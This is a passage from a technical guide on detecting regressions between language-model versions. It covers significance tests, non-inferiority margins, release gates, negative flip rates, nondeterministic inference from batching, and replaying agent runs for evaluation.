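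In 40 comparisons between models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, 11 gaps were unresolved. These included all seven gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were unresolved, despite the benchmark's 12,032 questions. The counts rise under stricter conditions:

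| Condition | Unresolved, 40 comparisons | Unresolved, 9 MMLU-Pro neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Each comparison tested once, on its own | 11 | 4 |
| Corrected for the number of comparisons | 14 | 4 |
| Valid under repeated looks | 14 | 5 |
| Questions grouped by subject | not tested | 6 |

False alarms accumulate over many tests, so the significance threshold needs to be corrected for the number of comparisons. A team that tests 20 harmless updates at the 5% level has a 64% chance of flagging at least one, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each p-value must be at most 0.25%. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict after the first test. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

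Unreported comparisons also count towards the correction for multiple tests. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) tested the differences in MMLU accuracy between nine well-known models. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas had only overall accuracies, so a paired analysis might well separate more of the models.

Checking one comparison repeatedly causes a similar problem. An evaluator who checks the p-value after every batch of prompts and stops as soon as it falls below 5% will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. Tests based on betting allow any number of checks. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets a quarter of the current stake on each disagreement being a regression. The stake grows by 25% after each regression and shrinks by 25% after each improvement. If the two versions are equally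 good, the game is fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can stop and report a drop as soon as it does.

These tests need more data. After the 9 regressions and 2 improvements in the earlier example, the stake is only 1.25⁹ × 0.75² = 4.2. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that a test valid at every look needs about 2.15 times as many prompts as a single planned test. The models ranked fifth and sixth differ by 1.9 points, which a single planned test can detect with about 5,800 questions. Continuous checking raises that to about 12,400, slightly more than the benchmark contains. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) combines both kinds of protection. It uses bets of this type to compare two models on ten groups of prompts while limiting the chance of any false alarm.

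Grouping by subject made the largest difference to the MMLU-Pro results. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and 432 questions would be enough to resolve that gap if they were independent. But much of the gap came from a few of the 14 subjects, and after allowing for this, Kotawala calculated that 13,621 questions would be needed. This correction makes sense if the 14 subjects represent a wider range that users might ask about, but it is too strict if users will ask only about these 14, in the same proportions.

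### "No significant drop" and "no worse than"

A test may find no significant drop because it has too little data. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, the documentation for a tool that compares two models, gives the example of HumanEval, where two models that agree on 90% of its 164 problems disagree on only about 16. At least 12 of those 16 must be regressions for the exact test to reach the 5% level, so the test will miss any net loss smaller than about 5 points.

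A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the candidate is not unacceptably worse than the baseline. Before running the test, the evaluator sets a margin, the largest acceptable drop. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is worse by at least that margin. The evaluator adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured drop to get a one-sided 95% upper bound, and the candidate passes only if this bound is smaller than the margin.

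The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows the results of both for the quantised Llama models from earlier and for an invented comparison on 100 prompts, with 6 regressions and 4 improvements. The margins are illustrative.

| Version | Measured change | Largest drop compatible with the data | Significant drop? | Non-inferior, 0.5-point margin? | Non-inferior, 2-point margin? |
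|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | +0.04 points | 0.3 points | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8-bit cache | −0.79 points | 1.1 points | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 points | 2.1 points | Yes | No | No |
| Invented, 100 prompts | −2.0 points | 7.2 points | No | No | No |

The 8-bit cache certainly lowers accuracy, but by less than 2 points. The invented candidate shows no significant drop, but it might still be 7 points worse. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, has a real example of a significant but small difference. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but all four differences were well within the declared margin of 10 points.

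The result depends on the margin, so the evaluator must choose it before seeing the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, rather than a round number. For grouped prompts, *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) calculates the test's confidence bound from whole groups.

Developers who claim that a compressed model is as good as the original rarely meet this standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 such claims from papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None came with a numerical margin declared in advance or with the per-question results a reader would need to check the claim.

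Singh also used the flip rates of compressed models on public benchmarks to calculate how many questions a test needs. For a 2-point margin, a test typically needed 2,164 questions on MMLU and 749 on GPQA, which is harder but has fewer flips. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

Singh intended these figures for equivalence tests, which must rule out both a gain and a drop larger than the margin. But the formula gives an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out the drop, when the two models are equally accurate. An equivalence test can fail on either side, so the chance of passing it is 60%, and raising that to 80% takes about 39% more questions. Singh's figures are still right for a developer checking for regressions, who normally needs only the non-inferiority test.

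### From a p-value to a release decision

NVIDIA's evaluation software has separate commands for investigating a change and for deciding whether to release it. The first, `nel compare`, uses the exact McNemar test that Kübler and colleagues describe. According to NVIDIA, it returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| PASS | No evidence of a meaningful regression |
| WARN | A significant change, but smaller than the chosen limit |
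| BLOCK | A significant regression larger than the limit |
| INCONCLUSIVE | Too few paired results to detect a regression as large as the limit |

The default limit of 5 points is generous. Under these rules, the 8-bit cache would get only a WARN even if the limit were lowered to 1 point. But in strict mode a WARN also returns an error code, which can stop an automated release until someone has looked at the flipped problems.

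The documentation describes pairing results by problem and repeat number. If the test counts repeats as separate pairs, its p-values will be too small, for the reason given above. A team can check by running A/A comparisons with its usual settings, which should find a significant regression no more than about 5% of the time.

The second command, `nel gate`, makes one decision from several benchmarks. NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates* describes a policy, written by the team, that sets the largest acceptable drop on each benchmark, for example 1 point on the most important ones and 1.5 points on others. The gate returns GO if every benchmark that can block the release passes, and NO-GO if any of them drops by more than its limit or is missing. When the baseline's accuracy is low, the policy can also limit the relative drop, since losing 1 point matters more at 10% accuracy than at 80%.

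The gate compares only the measured drop with the limit, so passing it is weaker evidence than passing a non-inferiority test. In NVIDIA's sample output, a candidate that lost 0.8 points on GPQA passes with a 1-point limit. Suppose that benchmark had 1,192 questions, as in Kübler and colleagues' experiments, and 4.8% of them flipped, which is typical in Singh's data. The standard error would be about 0.6 points, and the true drop could be as large as 1.8 points. The gate also calculates a 95% confidence interval, and a team that wants stronger evidence can require the whole interval to be within the limit.

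A stricter gate would still compare only averages, as do all the tests in this section, so a candidate passes whenever its improvements balance its regressions, however many there are of each. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals from public records. In 145 of them, the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. McNemar's test cannot find a drop in any of the 145, and with enough prompts they would all pass a non-inferiority test too. Determining whether the regressions are harmful or merely noise requires examining individual prompts.

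## Finding the particular prompts that got worse

If each version ran once per prompt, with its own random draws, a prompt's appearance in the list of regressions is only weak evidence that the candidate is less likely to succeed there. In the earlier A/A example, a version that succeeds 60% of the time "regressed" against itself in 24% of pairs. If the candidate's success rate has halved to 30%, a regression appears in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs, which is only 1.75 times as often. An evaluator who expected one prompt in 20 to have such a drop should now put the chance for a listed prompt at about one in 12.

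### Nine successes against six

Running each version several times on a prompt makes it possible to compare their success probabilities. Suppose the baseline succeeds in 9 of 10 runs and the candidate in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test fixes the total at 15 successes in 20 runs and calculates how often the baseline would get at least nine of them by chance alone. Of the 15,504 ways to choose which 15 runs succeed, 2,352 give the baseline nine or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.15.

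| Baseline | Candidate | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.15 |
| 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.07 |
| 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.03 |
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.003 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.0005 |

Detecting a fall in a prompt's success rate from 0.9 to 0.6 with 80% probability takes about 30 runs of each version. Sharing seeds between the versions gives only limited help. With ten shared seeds, even if the candidate succeeds only where the baseline does too, the expected result is three regressions and no improvements, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.125 in McNemar's exact test.

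Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per task. At $5 to $15 per run, one check of 50 tasks costs $25,000 to $75,000. About 100 runs is enough if the baseline's success rate is already known to be 90%. If the evaluator has to estimate both versions' success rates, the same test needs about 220 runs of each version. Bhardwaj's tool stops once the evidence is clear, which saved 78% of the runs in experiments on three agent tasks. It returns "inconclusive" when the runs don't provide enough evidence to decide.

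Cacioli's study of 2,000 questions, with ten runs per version, used a more lenient criterion than Fisher's test. It counts any change of two successes out of ten as reliable, including a fall from nine to seven, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.29. The criterion is more lenient because it applies one average margin of error to every question. Llama 3 was always right or always wrong on 1,430 questions, which lowers the average standard error to 6 points, compared with 16 points over ten runs for a question that a model gets right half the time. Still, many of the changes between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 are beyond doubt, because at least half of those that met the criterion were shifts of nine or ten successes.

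### A thousand tests at once

Testing 1,000 unchanged prompts at the 5% level can produce up to about 50 false alarms. Fisher's test usually produces fewer when there are few runs per prompt, and it never produces one for a prompt that both versions always solve. The Bonferroni correction guards against even a single false alarm, but it requires a p-value below 0.00005. With ten runs per version, only a drop from ten successes to none would meet that threshold.

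A more useful target is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the prompts that the evaluator flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level, here 5%:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 5% × k/m.
3. Flag the k prompts with the smallest p-values.

If the 50th smallest of 1,000 p-values is 0.0024, the evaluator can flag the 50 prompts with the smallest p-values, because 0.0024 is below 5% × 50/1,000 = 0.0025. Two or three of them may be false alarms, but the procedure doesn't identify which. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) makes the same point about its own results, where 77 of 166 tests passed. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence. When several prompts are variants of one question, a single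 test for the whole family is safer, as in *Incoherent Values?* (2026).

The betting tests described earlier have their own version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, called e-BH, which works however the results for different prompts depend on one another. To flag 50 of 1,000 prompts at the 5% level, each of the 50 stakes must have grown to at least 1,000/(50 × 0.05) = 400. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) probes a model repeatedly, then uses e-BH at the 10% level to decide which behaviours it really has.

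### Using the other prompts as a guide

A hierarchical model treats the true changes on all prompts as draws from one distribution, estimates that distribution from the whole benchmark, and uses it to moderate the change measured on each prompt. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2026) proposes a hierarchical model for benchmark scores and uses repeated answers to estimate each prompt's difficulty.

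The earlier fall from 9 of 10 to 6 of 10 is a measured drop of 30 points, with a noise variance of 0.9 × 0.1/10 + 0.6 × 0.4/10 = 0.033. If true changes across the benchmark average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 0.01), the best estimate of this prompt's true drop is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.033) = 23% of the measured drop, or about 7 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the estimate is about 22 points. The evaluator can estimate the variance of true changes by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured changes, as Sakib did with fault schedules.

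This method's weakness is the distribution it assumes. If a few prompts get much worse while the rest stay the same, a bell curve fits badly and the model will shrink its estimates of those real drops too. A mixture model with "unchanged" and "changed" groups of prompts suits that case better.

### Suspects improve when they get a second trial

A two-stage procedure needs far fewer runs. It screens every prompt with a small number of runs, then runs each flagged prompt many more times. Suppose both versions succeed 80% of the time on 950 of 1,000 prompts, and on the other 50 the candidate has fallen to 40%. The evaluator runs each version ten times per prompt and flags every prompt on which the candidate has at least three fewer successes. On average this flags 113 prompts, including 39 that got worse and 74 flagged by chance.

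On those first ten runs, the suspect prompts look 39 points worse on average. On fresh runs, the same candidate will do only about 14 points worse on them, because the evaluator chose them partly for bad luck that does not carry over. This is called regression to the mean, and it affects real regressions as well as false ones, since a prompt that truly lost 40 points is more likely to make the list if it seemed to lose 50.

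The evaluator should therefore judge the flagged prompts on the fresh runs only, because including the first ten runs would bring the bias back. With 40 new runs of each version and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the retest should confirm nearly all of the 39 real regressions and let through about one false alarm. The two stages use about 29,000 runs, against 100,000 for running both versions 50 times on every prompt. But the screen missed 11 real regressions, and a looser screen would miss fewer.

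Selection can also distort a study's summary figures. Among questions that Llama 3 usually got right, Cacioli found 105 deteriorations and no improvements under Llama 3.1. This was partly inevitable because the analysis left out questions that both versions always got right. Any question with a perfect score under Llama 3 could therefore remain only if Llama 3.1 had done worse on it.

An A/A comparison, which runs the baseline against itself, checks the whole procedure. If the procedure flags 80 prompts for the candidate and 20 in the A/A comparison, roughly a quarter of the 80 are probably false positives. One A/A comparison is not enough. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran an unchanged 4-billion-parameter model three times on 3,380 requests. Scores differed on 25 requests between the closest pair of runs and on 62 between the furthest pair. When Rane used the closest pair to set the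 noise level, the check rejected the third run, even though the model was the same. Rane recommends at least three reruns.

Shuffling existing runs avoids the need for new ones, but the result depends on how the runs are shuffled. Cacioli shuffled version labels in blocks and found that chance could produce up to 299 deteriorations for Qwen, more than the 254 observed. That is the limit expected from 560 coin tosses, one for each question that had changed in either direction, so the shuffling seems to have swapped all ten runs of a question at once. Such a swap reverses a change without removing it, so the test can show whether deteriorations outnumber improvements, but not whether the 254 were noise. Testing for noise requires randomly dividing each question's 20 runs between the two versions.

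### The negative flip rate

Researchers were counting regressions long before they tested single prompts this way. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers and defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. They were concerned about software pipelines whose later steps may rely on the old model's correct outputs, and about users who find new mistakes in photo collections that the old version had sorted correctly.

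Yan and colleagues found that two copies of one network, trained from different random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no gain in accuracy. Even an update from AlexNet to the far more accurate ResNet-152 had a negative flip rate of about 3%.

Focal distillation reduces negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with six times the weight on examples the old model got right. For a small network retrained on the same data, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging 16 networks for each version cut the negative flip rate to 1.70% without any imitation, which suggests that many flips come from quirks of a single training run. But averaging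 takes 16 times the computation.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the measure to language models. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on standard language tasks. Changing only the random seed gave negative flip rates of 2.3% to 4.2% on four of them. Updating to a larger BERT raised accuracy on one task by 0.35 points, but the negative flip rate was 2.82%, eight times the gain. Cacioli reports that Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) later reduced negative flips between language-model versions by up to 40% with an adapter trained for compatibility.

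Published rates are hard to compare because authors divide by different things. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) introduced the negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that are regressions. Yan and colleagues also used a relative rate, which compares the regressions with the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. The invented table of 500 prompts at the start, with its 25 regressions, gives four different answers:

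| Measure | Regressions divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate | All 500 prompts | 5.0% |
| Sheng and Lu's version | The baseline's 335 successes | 7.5% |
| Negative flip impact | The candidate's 145 failures | 17.2% |
| Relative negative flip rate | The 97 regressions expected from unrelated errors | 25.7% |

### Additions from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to correct the count of flips for luck, predict flips, and trace them through larger systems. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that a model may lose a correct answer that was only a lucky guess. With k options, they estimate the share of questions lost this way as (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b), where a and b are the accuracies before and after training. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, that is 0.2/3 ×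 0.3 = 2%. (The paper's own example subtracts about twice what its formula gives.) The correction assumes that the two models guess independently, but related models often favour the same wrong answer, so it may remove too much. It also adjusts only the total and does not identify which prompts were lucky guesses.

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after further training, and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, forgetting was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge.

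Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that would let a developer send risky prompts back to the old model. The new model's own confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions. Comparing the probabilities that the two versions give the same text more often helped on code and harder maths, but no signal worked everywhere. They sent the riskiest 10% of prompts to the old model in three trials, and only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three problems.

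Updating one part of a system can also cause flips that never reach the user. *RAGFlip* (2026) studied systems that retrieve documents before answering. After one change of retriever, the system no longer retrieved the relevant passage for 143 questions, but only 24 answers went from right to wrong. The system had already been answering the other 119 questions incorrectly, so every answer in this group that had been right became wrong.

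*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) traces many flips in classifiers to updates that add new categories, which shrink the margins between the existing ones.

### Do flips matter when accuracy holds?

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed language models with six methods and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original models, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. They argue that developers should measure how much a compressed model's behaviour has changed, as well as how often it is right, because it is supposed to be a substitute for the original.

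They also explained why the flips balance. An answer changes most easily when the model's top two options are almost equally probable, which tends to happen on questions it gets wrong. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, compression changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and only 5.0% of the right ones. When a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, it becomes right at least a third of the time, so the gains roughly cancel the losses.

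Kübler and colleagues reply that flips also occur when the model hasn't changed, as in their plain reruns, so a flip rate has no natural value that means "no damage", unlike the balance of regressions and improvements in McNemar's test.

To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs the flip rate of the unchanged model under the same conditions, and ideally a way to reduce it to zero. Rane first measured flips in ordinary use, where reordering the requests alone flipped 1.72% of scores. Seven speed-ups that should not change the answers flipped 1.47% to 1.78%, about the same as reordering, while an 8-bit cache flipped 3.36%. Rane then repeated everything with software that makes a request's arithmetic independent of the other requests on the server. The reruns and all seven speed-ups reproduced the original text exactly, but the 8-bit cache still flipped 3.91% of scores.

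So Kübler and colleagues are right that flips alone are not evidence of a change, but compression does change behaviour beyond the noise, as Dutta and colleagues say. Rane's results also show that subtracting the noise rate is a poor way to count the real flips, because it would leave a flip rate of 1.6% for the cache, less than half the rate the cache caused by itself. Noise and compression both cause flips on fragile prompts, often the same ones, so their effects are not additive.

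*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports similar results from larger tests of two models that choose from fixed options. Restarts and software changes flipped at most 0.92% of decisions, while 4-bit compression flipped 3.5% to 5.8%. On 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the larger model changed the total number of correct answers by only six, although 436 decisions got worse.

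These flips are not necessarily harmful. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often compression changes a model's most probable next token, in 802 altered copies of 19 models. The rate was close to the total variation between the original model and the altered copy, which is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. The flip rate is therefore a good measure of distance from the original, but Felicio stresses that this distance does not always correspond to accuracy.

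As evidence that flips do harm, Dutta and colleagues report that compressed models with many flips scored worse in an 80-question dialogue test judged by GPT-4. But heavier compression causes both more flips and more damage, so this correlation would appear even if balanced flips were harmless. A more direct test would run both versions many times on the flipped prompts and a few paraphrases of them, using the sampling that users get. If the success rates match, compression has only changed the answer where two answers were already almost equally likely. If the compressed version succeeds less often, those prompts have regressed, regardless of the average.

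### No regressions in n pairs

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent pairs and sees no regressions. If the true regression rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. A hundred clean pairs are therefore compatible with a regression rate of 3%, and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 clean pairs. Rane's 3,380 requests with no changed text give a bound of 0.09%. Blagojevich and Sunderland quote 0.15% for none in 2,400 because they use a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 with 3.7.

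Accuracy cannot fall by more than the regression rate, so the bound on that rate also limits the drop in average accuracy. Some prompts can still get worse. At a regression rate of 0.1%, a service with a million requests a day would have 1,000 regressions daily, and they could all fall on one kind of request.

The pairs must also be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred pairs from ten prompts are good evidence only about those ten prompts. If a developer fixes the failures and reruns the same prompts, a run with no failures no longer supports the bound.

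### Prompts that users depend on

Some prompts deserve a stricter rule than most. Harmon and colleagues observe that remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. Xie and colleagues suggest collecting critical use cases and requiring no regressions on them.

Taken literally, that requirement rejects good candidates. If a system succeeds 99% of the time on each of 100 critical prompts, running each prompt once will produce at least one failure 63% of the time, even if nothing has changed. It is better to apply the requirement to each prompt's success probability and to rerun any prompt that fails.

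False-discovery control is also unsuitable here, because it limits false alarms by letting more real regressions go undetected. On a critical prompt, a missed regression may lose the developer a customer, which is worse than the extra runs a false alarm requires. The developer can instead hold the candidate back until the evidence shows that it is good enough, as in a non-inferiority test. Showing with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time on one prompt takes 299 runs without a failure. Twenty such prompts need about 6,000 runs, which is practical for short answers but not for most agent tasks, so the list of critical prompts has to stay short.

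## Repeating a run exactly on real hardware and software

When a candidate fails a critical prompt, the developer will want to rerun that episode and see the same failure. On an ordinary language-model server, the failure often doesn't recur, even with the same model, prompt and seed.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so it should give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt. The answer can still vary because computers round numbers as they add them, which makes the sum depend on the order of addition.

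A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 3 + 3, depending on how it groups the additions. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then rounds 1,003 to 1,000 twice, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 and 6, and their sum rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but grouping can still change their results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example in Python: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

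A language model does a huge number of additions for every token. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides the additions among the chip's processors according to the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in its batch, two processors add two numbers each and then combine the results. If the batch has four rows, there is enough work to keep every processor busy, so one processor adds the whole row from left to right. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so their traffic can change the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of your result.

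When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can change which one ranks first. The model then generates every later token from the changed text. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego et al., 2026) tested 188 requests that asked a model to call a function. Changing the shape of the batch changed the call in two of them, which for an agent means taking a different action.

Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives identical results every time, according to Thinking Machines Lab. The lab argues that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, a common explanation for differences between runs, is therefore not the main cause. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers.

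With some software, however, sending requests one at a time does not guarantee identical answers. On NVIDIA's H100 chip, Qi and colleagues got different answers from a model that handled only one request at a time. At the 280th step of one answer, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to put another token ahead of it. The variation stopped when they switched off the default software for the model's attention layers.

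### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them placed the birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The 992 also diverged later, because the other eight can account for at most eight of the 80 versions.

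The remedy is to make the software batch-invariant, so that it adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. This requires rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Small differences can have larger effects in agents because they take many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated evaluations ten times on SWE-bench Verified. At temperature zero, success rates ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% for one agent and from 19.8% to 25.2% for another. Some of that spread may come from the test environment rather than from rounding.

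Temperature zero did not reduce the spread for any of the agents. It also lowered the share of problems that DeepSWE-preview solved, from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4%. This supports Miller's advice to test with greedy decoding only if the deployed model will use it too.

### What identical answers cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 1,000 short requests in 26 seconds with the usual software. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

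SGLang, another program for running language models, adopted the same kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% with two types of attention software, compared with 62% for the improved version above. The comparison is rough because the two teams used requests of different lengths. The slowdown can be much larger for large models. Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode on three large models in 2026, and it cut tokens per second by up to 74%.

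Several newer methods keep the fast kernels and control the conditions under which they run:

- **CoRun** processes each new prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches that it always pads to 256 places. Zhao and colleagues measured 15% to 324% more tokens per second than with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. CoRun works best when hundreds of requests are active, as in a large evaluation, because padding wastes most of the work when there are few.
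- **BlockLock** keeps the shape of the batch constant for the requests that need protection. It ran about 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but its guarantee doesn't cover a change in the number of requests per batch.
- **LLM-42** generates tokens on the fast path, checks them on a deterministic one and goes back if they differ. This suits a server where few requests need exact repetition. With ordinary batch-invariant kernels, *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single such request slowed the whole batch by 56%.

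Batch invariance is still a beta feature in vLLM. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, it runs on fairly recent NVIDIA chips, AMD's Instinct range and some Intel chips, and the developers have tested it on several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. It also covers random sampling. The documentation gives an example with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42, and says the output will be the same regardless of the other requests.

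The promise holds only for the same hardware and the same version of vLLM, as vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains. A developer who stores the baseline's answers and then upgrades the server should therefore run the baseline again before comparing it with a candidate.

According to the same page, vLLM uses seed 0 unless the user chooses another, so results stay consistent between runs even above temperature zero. Someone who restarts the program to collect a second, independent set of answers may get the first set again and wrongly conclude that the model has no sampling noise.

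### Two repeatable models can still have unrelated noise

A deterministic server makes each version's runs repeatable, but it doesn't couple the two versions. If the baseline always runs with seed 42 and the candidate with seed 43, each will repeat its own answers exactly, but their draws will be independent of each other.

Giving both versions the same seed couples them only if the sampler turns that seed into the same noise for the same token at the same position. SGLang's deterministic mode suits this because it uses a form of Gumbel-max sampling and computes the noise from the seed with a hash function. CoRun attaches the random generator to the request rather than to the request's place in the batch, so other users' requests can't shift the generator's draws. An evaluator can check that the coupling works by comparing how often the two versions agree when they share a seed and when they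 don't.

Coupling also works reasonably well without exact repeatability. Rounding changes only tokens that are nearly tied, so the scores of two models that share noise can still be strongly correlated. Exact repetition matters more for determining what happened in one episode, or for ruling out rounding as the cause of a flip, as Rane did for the 8-bit cache.

A deterministic test can hide variation that users will see. The batch-invariant kernels produced one answer about Feynman, while the ordinary server produced 80 different ones. If the candidate narrowly passes a prompt on a deterministic test server, some users of the ordinary server may get a failing answer.

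### Restoring an agent's surroundings

An agent's results also depend on everything its tools read or change. Files and databases are the easiest parts to restore. The evaluator takes a snapshot, a complete copy of their contents, and loads it before every run. If the simulator draws random events, the evaluator must either include the random number generator's seed and position in the snapshot or use event-keyed draws.

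A snapshot fixes only the starting state. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, resets the software to an identical state before each run, yet one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over repeated runs. *SaaS-Bench* concludes that the environment can't have caused this variation. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because page-loading times or background jobs can differ after an identical start.

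A simulator should start every run at the same date and move time forward by a fixed rule, such as one minute per tool call. With a real clock, the same refund request could succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday because the shop's 30-day return period had ended. A busy server could also make an agent miss a deadline it would otherwise have met.

Web pages and third-party services change without notice, and an evaluator can't reset them. A simulated replacement avoids this problem if it always gives the same reply to the same request. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten tools simulated this way, including a calendar, an email account and a weather service, so that any remaining differences between runs had to come from the model.

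In many agent tests, a second language model plays the customer. The evaluator can fix that model's version, instructions and seed, but must run it live because its replies depend on what the agent wrote. If the candidate asks a clearer question and gets a more useful reply, the comparison should include that as an effect of the candidate. Recorded replies would answer the baseline's question instead, and replays of logged user conversations have the same problem.

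Model-based graders add noise after the episode ends. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) recommends fixed rules, such as checking whether a refund appears in the database, for any result that people need to trust. Where only a model can judge the result, the evaluator should use the same grader version for both systems and score identical outputs only once.

Evaluators should also check which settings reached the model. Khatchadourian (2026) found in *Replayable Financial Agents* that the logs for runs with Anthropic's models recorded a temperature of zero, but the requests had not included a temperature, so those runs had used the provider's default.

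### Branching from a saved step

A developer can also save an episode partway through and continue it many times from that point. Shah uses this to find the step that caused a failure. The method restores the run just before a chosen step, lets the model decide again, continues to the end and counts how often the outcome is bad. It can also continue the run with another model from that step.

Suppose the baseline completed a refund and the candidate didn't. The developer can give the candidate the baseline's first two steps, then the first four, and so on. If the candidate usually fails after two steps and usually succeeds after four, it probably goes wrong at step 3 or 4.

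Letting the model redo step 2 also redraws everything after it, so a harmless early step can seem important only because a later, decisive step came out differently. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which redoing the decision still makes a detectable difference. Sharing random draws between the branches would separate the steps' effects more cleanly, but Shah leaves this for later work because it is hard to do once the texts diverge.

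Branching from saved states helps locate a fault, but it doesn't measure how often the candidate regresses, because the states come from the baseline's episodes and the candidate might never have reached them on its own. The tools also need to be simulated or reversible, since restoring a snapshot doesn't undo external actions such as sending an email.

### When the candidate asks something new

An evaluator can record a service's replies during the baseline's run and play them back later, instead of simulating the service. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every point at which an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Full replay returns all the recorded replies and repeats the run without calling the model. Cut-point replay returns some of them and runs the remaining steps live with new code.

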